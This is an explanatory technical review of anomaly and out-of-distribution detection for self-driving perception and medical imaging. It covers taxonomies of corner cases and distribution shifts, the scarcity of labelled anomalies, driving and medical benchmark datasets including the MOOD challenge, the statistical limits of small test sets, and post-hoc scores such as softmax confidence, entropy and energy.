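# Anomaly and out-of-distribution detection in autonomous driving and medical imaging: methods, scarce data and the gap to safe deployment

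## What the detectors are for, and what the surveys cover

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for data that depart from a normal pattern. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closely related and aims to identify inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers develop both for self-driving vehicles and medical imaging, where neural networks use images to make decisions that can injure people. Ordinary training gives these networks no way to reject an image unlike their training examples, so they process it like any other.

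Lost cargo is the standard example on the road. Driving systems commonly rely on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. A network trained on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, has 19 classes, and "crate" is not among them. When a crate lies in the lane, the network still gives each of the crate's pixels the highest-scoring of the 19 classes, so it may label the crate as road. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, count lost cargo, wildlife and debris among the objects these networks have no class for. They note that the network often assigns the wrong label with high confidence, so the software that plans the vehicle's path receives no warning of the error.

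In a hospital, the equivalent is a classifier trained to recognise lung disease from chest X-rays that receives a slice of a chest CT scan. A CT slice is a computed cross-section of the body, so it looks very different from the flat shadow picture of an X-ray, even when both show the same patient with the same disease. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, argue that any prediction from such an input is meaningless. They call it a silent failure when the classifier makes one anyway, because the clinician sees an ordinary-looking diagnosis and no warning.

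### A score, a threshold and an alarm

A detector supplies the missing warning. It computes an anomaly score s(x), a number that should be higher the more unusual the image x is, and compares it with a threshold τ. Hong and colleagues write the rule as

G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and G(x) = 0 if s(x) ≤ τ,

where 1 means an alarm. For pixels the rule is the same, except that s(x) is now a map with one score for each of the H × W pixels in the image. Comparing every score with τ gives a mask of zeros and ones that outlines the unusual region. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, define OOD segmentation by such a mask. Their reason for preferring it in driving is practical: an alarm for the whole image reveals that something is wrong somewhere, and a vehicle that has to steer around an object needs to know where it is. A hospital system that only has to turn away wrongly routed scans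 can manage with one score per image.

The score has no natural unit, and the formula does not set the threshold τ. Lowering it catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The formula also leaves out the fallback, which is what the system does after an alarm. Zhao and colleagues mention alerting the driver or driving more cautiously. In medicine, the usual proposal is to pass the scan to a human expert.

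The sign of the score varies between papers. Some researchers define a score that is high for familiar inputs and raise the alarm when it falls below the threshold. The difference is only one of convention.

### Finding the anomaly, or guarding another model

The same scoring methods serve two jobs, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from running them together.

In one use, the anomaly is the finding, and the detector does not need another network. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that learn from scans without visible disease and then mark whatever deviates from them, such as a tumour, a haemorrhage or an inflamed area. It compares this with how clinicians read scans, noticing something suspicious before they settle on a disease.

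The detector's other job is to protect a main-task model, the network that names the disease or labels the road. An alarm means that nobody should rely on the main-task model's output for that input. Hong and colleagues call this model's work the "base task" and treat OOD detection as an adjunct to it.

A lesion finder would still be useful without the main-task model, but a guard would have no model to protect. The two should also sometimes give opposite outputs for the same image. If a classifier trained to recognise lung tumours receives a clear X-ray of one, a lesion finder should flag the image but a guard should not, since the classifier is meant to handle such images.

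In driving, one alarm can flag both a model's error and a hazard on the road. The segmentation network gets the crate in the lane wrong, and the vehicle must also avoid the crate. With radar, an alarm can instead flag an object that does not exist. Radar waves bounce off guardrails and smooth walls and produce false echoes of vehicles, which engineers call ghost targets. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) includes methods for detecting them. When an alarm identifies a ghost target, the system should delete it rather than brake for it.

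*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes online use, as a warning system in the vehicle, from offline use, in which developers run the detector over large amounts of recorded data to select scenes for training or testing. In medicine, a physician can label images that the detector flags as showing a disease outside the classifier's categories, and developers can use those images to update the classifier. A missed anomaly does much less harm offline, where it means one fewer useful training image.

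### The same words in different senses

Bogdoll and colleagues use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, object to such loose usage. They define an edge case as a rare or new situation that needs specific design attention, and treat anomalies as a subset of edge cases. They also report a proposal to distinguish edge cases, which occur at the limit of one operating parameter, from corner cases, in which several normal parameters combine into a rare situation. They still review research on both together because other authors often use the terms interchangeably.

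Definitions of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) also vary. Shoeb and colleagues reserve it for objects from entirely unknown classes and use "anomaly" for rare members of a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, start from a wider definition that includes unseen classes, familiar objects with unfamiliar features, and changes in appearance caused by light or weather. They give a car with a large bullbar as an example of an OOD input, but under Shoeb and colleagues' definitions it would be an anomaly, not OOD.

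In medicine the dispute is about scope. Hong and colleagues accept that OOD detection is formally a special case of anomaly detection, in which the training data are treated as "normal". They still exclude lesion finding from their survey because they consider it a separate task, even when a paper's authors call it OOD detection. Liu and colleagues survey the work that Hong and colleagues exclude, and describe the image-level version as closely related to OOD detection.

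Broad definitions fit both sectors best. An anomaly is an input, or part of one, that departs from what is normal for the task. An in-distribution input resembles a model's training data, while an OOD input differs from that data in type, object classes or recording conditions. By these definitions, a tumour is always an anomaly relative to healthy tissue, but it is OOD only if the model's training data contained no such tumours.

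An input is therefore OOD only relative to a particular model. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy scenes to the training set. Rahmani and colleagues quote an older observation that an edge case stops being one once it has been identified and handled. This matters for outlier exposure, a common method in which developers train a model on stand-in anomalies from other datasets so that it reacts to real ones. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects that a model has met in this way are still OOD for it. The method works only if the model also reacts to objects that were not among the stand-ins.

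Whether an input should trigger an alarm depends on the model's task as well as its training data. Hong and colleagues point out that a familiar object in front of a new background should trigger an alarm if the model classifies scenes, but not if it names objects.

### Uncertainty is a different quantity

Neither job is the same as uncertainty estimation, which measures how sure a model is of its prediction. Hong and colleagues set out one way to divide the total:

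predictive uncertainty = aleatoric + model + distributional uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, for example from noise or from two diseases that look alike, and more training data will not remove it. Model uncertainty reflects how well the model matches its training data. Distributional uncertainty arises from a mismatch between the new image and the training set, and it is the only one of the three that an OOD detector is after. (The model and distributional parts together make up what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce.)

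High total uncertainty therefore does not always mean that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can be very unsure about an X-ray on the border between two of its listed diseases, even if the training set contains hundreds like it. Shoeb and colleagues make the same point about road pixels. They find that entropy, which measures how evenly the predicted probability is spread over the classes, is a reliable OOD score only where no familiar inputs are ambiguous. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar object, for example when it labels a crate as road. Lesion finding has even less to do with uncertainty, since a system can be quite certain that a scan contains a tumour.

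Uncertainty estimation and OOD detection are also tested differently. An image's true uncertainty can't be labelled, so researchers judge uncertainty estimates indirectly, sometimes by how well they pick out OOD inputs. OOD detection can be tested directly, because a test set can record, for example, whether a disease was missing from the training set. Uncertainty scores are still popular as OOD detectors, largely because they are simple to implement.

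### Five levels of corner case on the road

The most common way to classify unexpected cases in driving is the five-level scheme that Breitenstein and colleagues describe. Its levels are ordered from the easiest to detect, in theory, to the hardest.

A pixel-level anomaly is a fault in the pixel values, as when low sun overexposes the image at the end of a tunnel. A domain-level anomaly changes the appearance of the whole scene while its contents stay familiar, as after heavy snow. An object-level anomaly is an unknown kind of object, such as a bear in a residential street. A scene-level anomaly involves only known objects, but in an unusual place (a fallen tree across the road) or in unusual numbers (a demonstration). A scenario-level anomaly can be recognised only from a sequence of images, as when a person hidden by a parked construction trailer suddenly steps into the road.

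The levels need different outputs. Breitenstein and colleagues want a mask for an unknown object, a label for the whole image when a crowd is unusually large, and a point in time for a scenario. They admit that it is an open question how to combine these into one general measure.

The scheme works by example, which makes it easy to understand, but Schmidt and colleagues object to this reliance on examples. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly. Yet according to Schmidt and colleagues, the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which take over the driving under set conditions, operate only in jams. A situation that seems exceptional to a person may therefore be the one the training data covers most thoroughly.

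Their alternative starts from those data. If P is the distribution of the training set, a new image x with correct label y is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0. They then separate two ways in which this can happen:

- In a covariate corner case the image as a whole is improbable, P(x) ≈ 0, while the label is familiar, P(y) > 0. Fog is an example.
- In a semantic corner case the label is improbable, P(y) ≈ 0, and so is one patch of the image, although the image as a whole still looks like the training scenes. The crate in the lane belongs here.

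Pixel-level and domain-level cases are classed as covariate, and object-level and scene-level cases as semantic. The scene level is an awkward fit, because a tree lying across the road is a known object and is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. Some scenario-level cases fit neither category. A child behind a parked car is not in the image, so no score computed from that image can reveal the child. A learned habit of slowing down near parked cars helps instead.

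This definition is cleaner, but it is not yet enough to build a detector from. Taken literally, a finite training set gives zero probability to every image outside it. Designers therefore have to decide how much an image can differ from the training examples and still count as familiar, and detection methods differ largely in how they set that limit.

### Three kinds of shift in the hospital

Hong and colleagues base their medical scheme on seven factors that can differ between a new image and the training set: modality (the imaging technique), body area, imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and preprocessing, class of target, and cohort (the group of patients). They sort these factors into three kinds of shift.

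Contextual shift occurs when an image is of the wrong modality or body area for the model, like the CT slice given to the X-ray classifier. It usually comes from human error or a malicious attack, and Hong and colleagues would reject such images without hesitation.

Semantic shift occurs when an image contains a class that was absent from training, such as a rare disease. For segmentation, they apply the term only when the targets are lesions, because the set of organs is fixed. For a network that outlines COVID-19 lesions in chest CT scans, a scan of a patient with fungal pneumonia is a semantic shift.

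Covariate shift covers the remaining four factors. The classes are familiar, but the recording conditions or the population differ. Examples are a child's chest X-ray given to a model trained on adults, an image from a new scanner, and a blurred exposure.

An older framework for everyday photographs had only semantic and covariate shift. Hong and colleagues added contextual shift because the older framework groups together problems of very different difficulty. For example, if a model is trained on normal-contrast chest X-rays, a CT slice and a poor-contrast X-ray of a patient with lung opacity (a cloudy area on the image) would both count as covariate shift. The model cannot read the CT slice but may well read the X-ray correctly.

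Contextual anomalies and contextual shifts are easy to confuse. In driving, a contextual anomaly is a known object in an unusual place, while in medical imaging, a contextual shift is an image of the wrong type. The five driving levels have no obvious category for images of the wrong type, probably because a driving model gets images from a camera fixed to the vehicle, whereas a medical model can be sent an image from any machine in the hospital.

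Covariate shift differs from the other two in that it is unclear whether the detector should flag it at all. Hong and colleagues want training sets to vary widely in view, quality and cohort so that the main-task model learns to handle such variation. When one detector for head CT scans missed faint noise or a left-to-right flip, they did not count this as a flaw in the method, because they think the main-task model should tolerate such small changes. A detector that flags scans from every new scanner might be correct by definition but still be useless in a clinic.

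### Which survey covers what

The surveys divide the field along these lines, and few of them look across from one sector to the other.

| Survey | Year | Sector | Scope | Headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitenstein and colleagues | 2021 | Driving | Deep learning on camera images and video, by corner-case level | Training without anomalies currently seems the most effective route |
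| Bogdoll and colleagues | 2022 | Driving | Camera, lidar, radar, combined sensors, behaviour of other road users | Camera methods lead; other sensors lack benchmarks |
| Hong and colleagues | 2024 | Medical | Guards for classification and segmentation models | Success on contextual and covariate shift, weak results on unseen diseases |
| Rahmani and colleagues | 2024 | Driving | Perception, trajectories, cases drawn from expert knowledge | Earlier surveys centre on perception and neglect how to assess detectors |
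| Shoeb and colleagues | 2025 | Driving | Unknown objects in camera images, on two obstacle benchmarks | Benchmarks have saturated; real-world use is the open problem |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | Driving | Pixel-level OOD methods in four groups | Simple scores from trained networks underlie most later methods |
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | Both, plus industry and remote sensing | Three-dimensional data such as lidar scans and MRI | Sparse, irregular data make the boundary of the familiar harder to draw |
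| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Medical | Lesion finding from normal images only; 149 studies, 16 datasets | Promising for screening; clinical use needs further validation |

Coverage is also uneven within the surveys. Bogdoll and colleagues list 25 methods for cameras and four for lidar, the laser sensor that measures depth, and attribute part of the difference to the shortage of labelled anomalies outside camera data. They exclude images altered by an attacker and pixel-level faults, such as a leaf on the windscreen. Hong and colleagues, however, include the comparable medical problem, poor-quality images. Applying conclusions from one survey to the other's field therefore requires checking what each one includes.

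The surveys are limited to published experiments, nearly all on fixed collections of images, and seldom cover detectors in use in a vehicle or a hospital. Liu and colleagues describe flagging suspicious cases and supporting triage as potential uses. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how OOD segmentation affects the planning of a vehicle's movements. In their tables, Bogdoll and colleagues label a method "online" if its developers, or those of a comparably demanding method, report online operation or more than ten frames per second. The label refers to speed, and a method can receive it without ever having been used in traffic.

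## How few labelled anomalies there are, and how test sets are made

Ordinary driving datasets can have hundreds of thousands of frames. But one of the main test sets for unknown road obstacles has 327 images, and a widely used set of head CT images for detecting bleeding has 200. Sets this small limit what we can conclude from an accuracy figure, and extra effort only partly fixes the shortage.

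### Why labels are scarce

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite estimates from the US-based AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. But any single vehicle seldom meets such an object. Several hours of recorded ordinary driving supplied only two of the 70 anomaly sequences in their dataset, and the team staged the other 68 on quiet roads. Two people watched for traffic from either end, a third put an object such as a chair or a surfboard in the lane, and a fourth drove at no more than 50 km/h. Whenever a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and cleared the road. Labelling then took about six hours per scene.

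Nobody can list in advance what to collect, either. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that most test sets define an anomaly as anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. That category is open-ended and includes pianos, elephants and any cargo that might fall off a lorry.

Medical images are plentiful, but well-labelled abnormal ones are not. Liu and colleagues note that some rare diseases and early-stage lesions make up only a very small share of clinical data. Outlining a lesion takes a specialist, whose time is expensive, and two specialists may draw the edge in different places. Some lung nodules are nearly as bright as the healthy tissue around them and have blurred borders, so there may be no single correct outline to score a detector against.

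Hospitals also cannot share scans freely. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) names data ownership and patient privacy as important constraints on medical datasets. A patient with a very rare disease may be identifiable from the diagnosis and the hospital alone. Street images raise privacy problems too, but Nekrasov and colleagues dealt with them by blurring number plates and replacing faces with generated ones.

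Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. Extra driving mostly adds ordinary scenes, and most of the anomalies it does add are of the commoner kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical tool for estimating how many species a survey has missed, puts the chance that the next anomaly is of an unrecorded kind at about

f₁ / N,

where N is the number of anomalies recorded so far and f₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. If a fleet had logged 1,000 anomalies, and 200 of them were the only one of their kind, about one in five new anomalies would still be of a new kind. Developers could train on all 1,000 and would still not know how the model handles that fifth.

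Extra scans usually come from other hospitals with different scanners and patients. Zimmerer, Full and colleagues (2022) warn in *MOOD 2020* that combining sources can spoil a test. If the healthy scans come from one hospital and the diseased ones from another, a detector can score well by recognising the scanner.

### Three ways to build a driving test set

The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues covers 16 public driving datasets and sorts them into three groups: real anomalies in real scenes, artificial anomalies pasted into real scenes, and fully simulated scenes. Twelve of the 16 have real anomalies, though some of these are ordinary objects that researchers declared anomalous.

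| Test set | Source of the anomalies | Test images | Object types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Real, placed on the road | 1,043 | 7 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Obstacle Track | Real, placed on the road | 327 | 31 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Anomaly Track | Real, from web photographs | 100 | 26 |
| Vistas-NP | Real, ordinary classes withheld from training | 11,167 | 4 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into Cityscapes | 1,000 | 12 |
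| StreetHazards | Simulated | 1,500 | 250 |
| CARLA-WildLife | Simulated | 1,210 | 18 |

Lost and Found, from 2016, was the first dataset to concentrate on small road hazards. Its makers filmed objects on streets and car parks around Stuttgart. They also labelled children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for both. The team behind Fishyscapes, a benchmark from 2019, removed those sequences and redrew the outlines, which left 275 test images and 100 for validation. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, prepared a similar clean version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, with 1,043 images and 1,709 instances in 7 categories. (An instance here is a connected patch of anomalous pixels.)

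These numbers overstate the dataset's variety, because many of the images are neighbouring frames of the same videos, from only 12 scenes. Chan and colleagues therefore aimed for variety in their own benchmark. Its Obstacle Track has far fewer images (327, with 388 instances) but 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. It covers night and snow, but still has only eight scenes. For the Anomaly Track, they took 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene. At least three people reviewed every labelled image, and the team keeps the test labels private so that developers cannot tune a method to them.

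A real object on a real road has the right shadow, texture and blur, and the camera records it as it would in traffic. But staging these scenes is slow, as described above, and dangerous ones, such as a mattress in front of a car at motorway speed, can't be staged at all. Web photographs need no staging, but their viewpoints vary, whereas a vehicle's camera has a fixed position. Some also show the anomaly in the sky, where it is not a hazard.

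Withholding classes is a much easier way to get real test images. Vistas-NP removes every image containing people from the training data of a large street dataset and treats people as the anomaly, which yields 11,167 test images. BDD-Anomaly does the same with motorcycles, bicycles and trains. Large test sets are useful, but people and bicycles are among the most common things on a street, so success at detecting them is weak evidence that a method can detect lost cargo.

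Pasting lets researchers choose any object and gives them its exact outline, since they know which pixels they changed. Fishyscapes Static blends animals, sofas, boats and other objects cut from a general photograph collection into Cityscapes scenes. However, a detector may learn to spot the pasting. To guard against this, Fishyscapes also alters the rest of the image, so that changed pixels alone don't reveal the pasted object. It also includes pasted objects from known classes, which a detector should not flag, so a detector that flags a pasted car is responding to the editing. Neither safeguard makes pasted scenes plausible. In WD-Pascal, a set of 70 images with pasted animals, some animals are incomplete or the wrong size.

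Simulation gives developers the most control, because they can stage a crash without hurting anyone and be certain that the test objects never appeared in training. StreetHazards, built in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, has 250 different inserted objects, many more than any real set, but most of them sit where they do not matter to the driver. CARLA-WildLife places its objects on the road ahead and includes the distance to every pixel, but its scenes have no other traffic. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a CARLA set whose labels also record whether an object is harmful or harmless, judged by its position relative to a danger zone. Few real sets have such labels. All of these scenes look simulated, and Bogdoll and colleagues caution that a method that works on synthetic images may not be reliable on real ones.

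Developers mostly cannot make up for the sets' small size by pooling them, because the labelling rules differ. An object that is an anomaly in one set can be background or an ignored region in another. Bogdoll and colleagues name only four sets that developers could sensibly combine: Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, and Street Obstacle Sequences, which has 1,129 labelled frames from 20 videos.

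### Lidar has a benchmark now, radar hardly

In their 2022 survey of methods, Bogdoll and colleagues found that lidar and radar lacked the benchmarks that cameras had. The dataset survey a year later found little change, with only the CODA sets including lidar recordings. Their makers had drawn boxes around the anomalies on the camera images, not in three dimensions.

STU, the staged dataset by Nekrasov and colleagues, filled much of this gap in 2025. They describe it as the first public road-anomaly dataset with dense three-dimensional labels. An earlier dataset of small obstacles used a coarser lidar, with 16 beams compared with STU's 128, and two others with real lidar anomalies belong to a company that does not release them. STU has 51 sequences for testing and 19 for validation. Other researchers have also used STU. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*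 (2026) reports tests on it and on SemanticKITTI, an ordinary lidar dataset whose catch-all classes "other-structure" and "other-object" stand in for anomalies.

STU's scoring rules make the task easier than detecting anomalies on the road. The labels reach 150 metres, but scoring stops at 50 because the SemanticKITTI labels used for training stop there. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in under two seconds. Scoring also ignores objects that return fewer than five laser points. It ignores parking meters, utility boxes and lamps too, which appear in the training data without a class of their own. Nekrasov and colleagues found that current methods react strongly to such objects. The benchmark does not penalise these alarms, though they would be false alarms on a street.

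Radar still lacks suitable anomaly datasets. The only radar entry in Li and colleagues' dataset table is for remote sensing. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) covers vehicles, but it is about false echoes, so it cannot show whether a radar-based detector would detect a real object such as a crate.

### Sixteen medical datasets and no common test

Liu and colleagues tabulate the 16 public datasets that researchers commonly use for lesion finding.

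| Imaging type | Datasets | What counts as the anomaly | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | RSNA, VinDr-CXR, CheXpert, COVID-19 | Pneumonia and other chest disease | Whole image; VinDr-CXR also has boxes |
| Brain MRI | Brain MRI, BraTS2021 | Tumours | Outlines |
| Brain MRI | Brain Tumor MRI | Tumours | Whole image |
| Brain MRI | IXI | None, healthy volunteers only | None |
| CT | LiTS | Liver tumours | Outlines |
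| CT | HeadCT | Bleeding in the skull | Whole image |
| Retinal photograph | ADAM | Macular degeneration | Outlines or regions |
| Retinal photograph | LAG | Glaucoma | Whole image |
| Retinal cross-section (OCT) | OCT2017 | Fluid, deposits, abnormal vessels | Whole image |
| Magnified skin photograph | ISIC2018 | Melanoma and other lesions | Whole image |
| Endoscopy | Hyper-Kvasir | Polyps in the bowel | Outlines |
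| Microscope slide | Camelyon16 | Cancer spread to lymph nodes | Patches or regions |

With a whole-image label, researchers can check whether a detector flags a diseased patient, but not whether it reacted to the lesion or to a pacemaker. Only six of the 16 datasets mark the diseased area closely enough to check this, and two of those come from the same brain-tumour competition, BraTS. Tests of localisation therefore cover only five well-known conditions, although Liu and colleagues name the discovery of rare and unknown abnormalities as a main purpose of these detectors.

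The image counts need the same caution as those from driving videos. The usual LiTS test has 1,000 slices with tumours, but they come from a collection of 130 patient scans, and neighbouring slices of one liver look nearly identical.

The definition of "normal" varies between datasets. In ISIC2018 the normal class is a mole, and in IXI it is a healthy brain. Researchers often train on IXI and test on BraTS, so scanner differences can be mistaken for disease, as Zimmerer and colleagues warn. Papers also split the same dataset differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that the field has no unified benchmark and that studies are difficult to compare directly, so they review the datasets instead of ranking the methods by published scores.

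Benchmarks for guards, which protect a main-task model, are similarly limited. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* reports that three-dimensional scans had no established benchmark with a suitable set-up. Earlier sets were partly private, tested only one kind of shift, or had no main task for the guard to protect. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) assembles three medical OOD benchmarks from 14 datasets, which makes comparison easier, but it is not yet an agreed standard.

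### The hidden cases of the MOOD challenge

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), a competition that Zimmerer and colleagues have run since 2020, is the closest thing to a neutral medical test. They keep the test cases secret because competitors who knew that the anomalies were, say, brain tumours could train an ordinary tumour detector on another dataset and win without solving the problem.

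The 2020 edition used brain MRIs of healthy adults aged 22 to 35, all taken with the same scanner model and protocol, and abdominal CTs of people aged 50 or over who were due for bowel screening at 15 centres. Competitors received 800 brain scans and 550 abdominal scans without visible anomalies. The organisers kept 688 brain and 599 abdominal cases for scoring whole scans, and 542 brain and 358 abdominal cases for scoring individual pixels. They cropped and resampled all the images and shifted their brightness, without disclosing how, so that nobody could match them to the public originals.

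They made most of the anomalies by altering healthy scans, in seven categories. Three are local:

- an ordinary picture, such as a gorilla, rendered into the tissue;
- an added tumour or other lesion;
- a local corruption, such as shuffled pixels or changed contrast.

The other four affect the whole scan: missing slices, obvious alterations such as heavy blurring, rare medical conditions, and slight deformations that only someone who has seen many scans would notice. The whole-scan test also includes a few natural abnormalities that at least two people had checked several times.

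An inserted anomaly has a known, exact outline, which no radiologist could draw. Competitors had to submit their software, which the organisers ran on the hidden cases. They could first try it on four practice cases per collection, three of which contained a sphere of random brightness.

Secrecy protects the test only partly, because it hides the particular anomalies but not how the organisers made them. Competitors can guess that the organisers altered healthy scans, and the winners of both the 2020 and 2021 contests trained on artificial anomalies of their own. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, the design document for a later edition, still specifies a majority of artificial cases, although the organisers had added more clinically relevant ones after earlier methods struggled with them.

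### When "normal" scans contain disease

Lesion finders learn from scans that someone has judged healthy, and that judgement can be wrong. Zimmerer and colleagues acknowledge that their own training data could contain such errors. A radiologist might have missed a polyp, or overlooked an abnormal kidney because it was not the reason for the examination. They also mention an experiment in which many trained radiologists overlooked an image of a gorilla in the scan while counting lung nodules.

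The effect on a detector is easiest to see if it scores images by their improbability, s(x) = −log p(x). Suppose a share ε of the training scans contains a missed lesion. The detector then learns the mixture

p(x) = (1 − ε) · p_healthy(x) + ε · p_missed(x).

For an image with that kind of lesion, p_healthy(x) is close to zero, so the score would be extremely high if the training data were clean. With contamination, the second term keeps p(x) above zero, which limits the score, and the limit falls as ε grows. If a detector compares each new scan with its closest match in the training set, one contaminated scan may be enough to make it treat the lesion as normal. The problem most affects diseases that people overlook, which are also those for which a second reader would be most useful.

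Contamination of the test set, by contrast, makes a good detector look worse. A detector might wrongly flag 5% of healthy scans and catch 90% of diseased ones. If 2% of the "normal" test scans are actually diseased, its measured false-alarm rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.7%. This is about a third too high, because correct alarms on the diseased scans are counted as false.

Zimmerer and colleagues expect little effect on their results, because the test set is large and the same for every team. This is a fair argument for trusting the ranking, but not the scores themselves. They did not measure how much disease their training scans contain. Most MOOD anomalies are artificial and unlike a missed polyp, so a detector that had learned to ignore polyps would score almost as well. The organisers treat polyps as normal in this dataset because they knew the training scans might include them.

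Researchers take "normal" training slices from BraTS, a brain tumour dataset, by choosing slices of a patient's brain in which no tumour is marked. A tumour can compress tissue some distance away, so some of these slices may show its effects.

### From 31 obstacles to the next one

A benchmark score is useful mainly for predicting how well a method will handle anomalies outside the benchmark. How reliable that prediction can be depends much more on the number of different anomalies in the benchmark than on the number of images.

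Suppose a detector finds 350 of the 388 instances in the SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle Track, or 90%. If the instances were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 87% to 93%, which is respectably narrow. They are not independent, because a detector that misses one sleigh will probably miss the next. The usual correction is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of instances, m the average number per type (here 388/31, or about 12.5) and ρ the correlation between instances of one type. With ρ = 0.3, the 388 instances are worth about 87 independent ones. With ρ = 1 they are worth 31. A detector that handles 28 of 31 types, again 90%, has an interval from about 75% to 97%.

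Even a perfect result leaves a good deal open. If the true share of types that a detector misses is q, the chance of seeing no miss among k types is (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the largest q that the result cannot rule out:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For 31 types, q is 9%, so a detector with a perfect score might still miss one type of obstacle in eleven. For LostAndFound-NoKnown, q is 35% because the set has only 7 categories, even though it contains 1,709 instances. Lowering q to 1% would require testing about 300 types with no misses. StreetHazards comes close with 250 objects, but they are digital models in a simulator.

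The number of object types depends partly on judgement. Bogdoll and colleagues count 42 in Lost and Found, while Chan and colleagues count nine in its test images before filtering.

These calculations also assume that the 31 types are a random sample of what lies on roads, but researchers chose objects they could carry, that fit no Cityscapes class and that were safe to leave on a quiet street for a few minutes. No formula corrects for the loads, animals and wreckage they could not have used, so the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals above. Chan and colleagues write that their datasets are nowhere near large enough to represent every type of anomaly, and that nobody should read a benchmark result as a safety guarantee.

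Some evidence suggests that a small catalogue of anomalies can at least show which method is better. Zimmerer and colleagues tested the eight MOOD entries on 100 scans in which the only anomalies were inserted spheres and cubes, and the same entry won as on the full hidden test. Agreement between the two full rankings ranged from 0.36 to 1.0, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical order. But both tests relied mainly on artificial changes to scans from the same two collections.

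The results are worse when the kind of anomaly changes. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that the winning whole-scan method from MOOD 2022 reached an AUROC of 0.56 on CT images when rerun on a different benchmark, with other shifts in scans and patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing would give 0.5. The exact figure calls for some caution because the team that made the comparison also designed the new benchmark and had finished second in the same contest. They attribute the result to MOOD's synthetic anomalies coming from known types of transformation, which lets a method win by learning to recognise those transformations.

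## Scores taken from the network that does the main task

The easiest way to get an anomaly score is to take it from a network that is already in use. A disease classifier or a road-segmentation network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which may differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. Developers can compute a score from these numbers without changing the network, so researchers call such methods post-hoc. *SABRE* (2026), a study of how to choose between these detectors, describes their main benefit as avoiding the effort and instability of retraining. They also suit fields with few labelled anomalies because most need only normal training data, although several work best when developers also tune them on some anomalies.

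For each image, the network's second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines these into one number per class, called a logit (z₁ to z_K for K classes). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A detector can take its score from the features, the logits or the probabilities.

### Probabilities, logits and energy

Softmax gives class k the probability

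p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The simplest score, maximum softmax probability, treats a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar image:

s(x) = 1 − max p_k.

Suppose a classifier for three lung diseases outputs the logits 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so the first disease gets a probability of 403.4 / 407.1, or 99.1%. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the three diseases, so they only compare those diseases with one another and don't show whether the patient has any of them. A CT slice or a holiday photograph that produced the same logits would also get 99.1%.

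Confidence also does not necessarily fall as images become more unusual. The last layer mostly multiplies the features by fixed weights, so doubling the strength of every feature would roughly double the logits, to about 12, 2 and 0, and raise the top probability to 99.995%. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high for OOD inputs.

Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

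H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the logits 6, 1 and 0 it is 0.057, out of a possible 1.10, so it does not flag this input either.

Both scores ignore the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 4 from each gives 2, −3 and −4, and exactly the same probabilities. The level could be informative, since an unfamiliar image might provide little evidence for any class. Two other scores keep it:

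- maximum logit: s(x) = −max z_k
- energy: s(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

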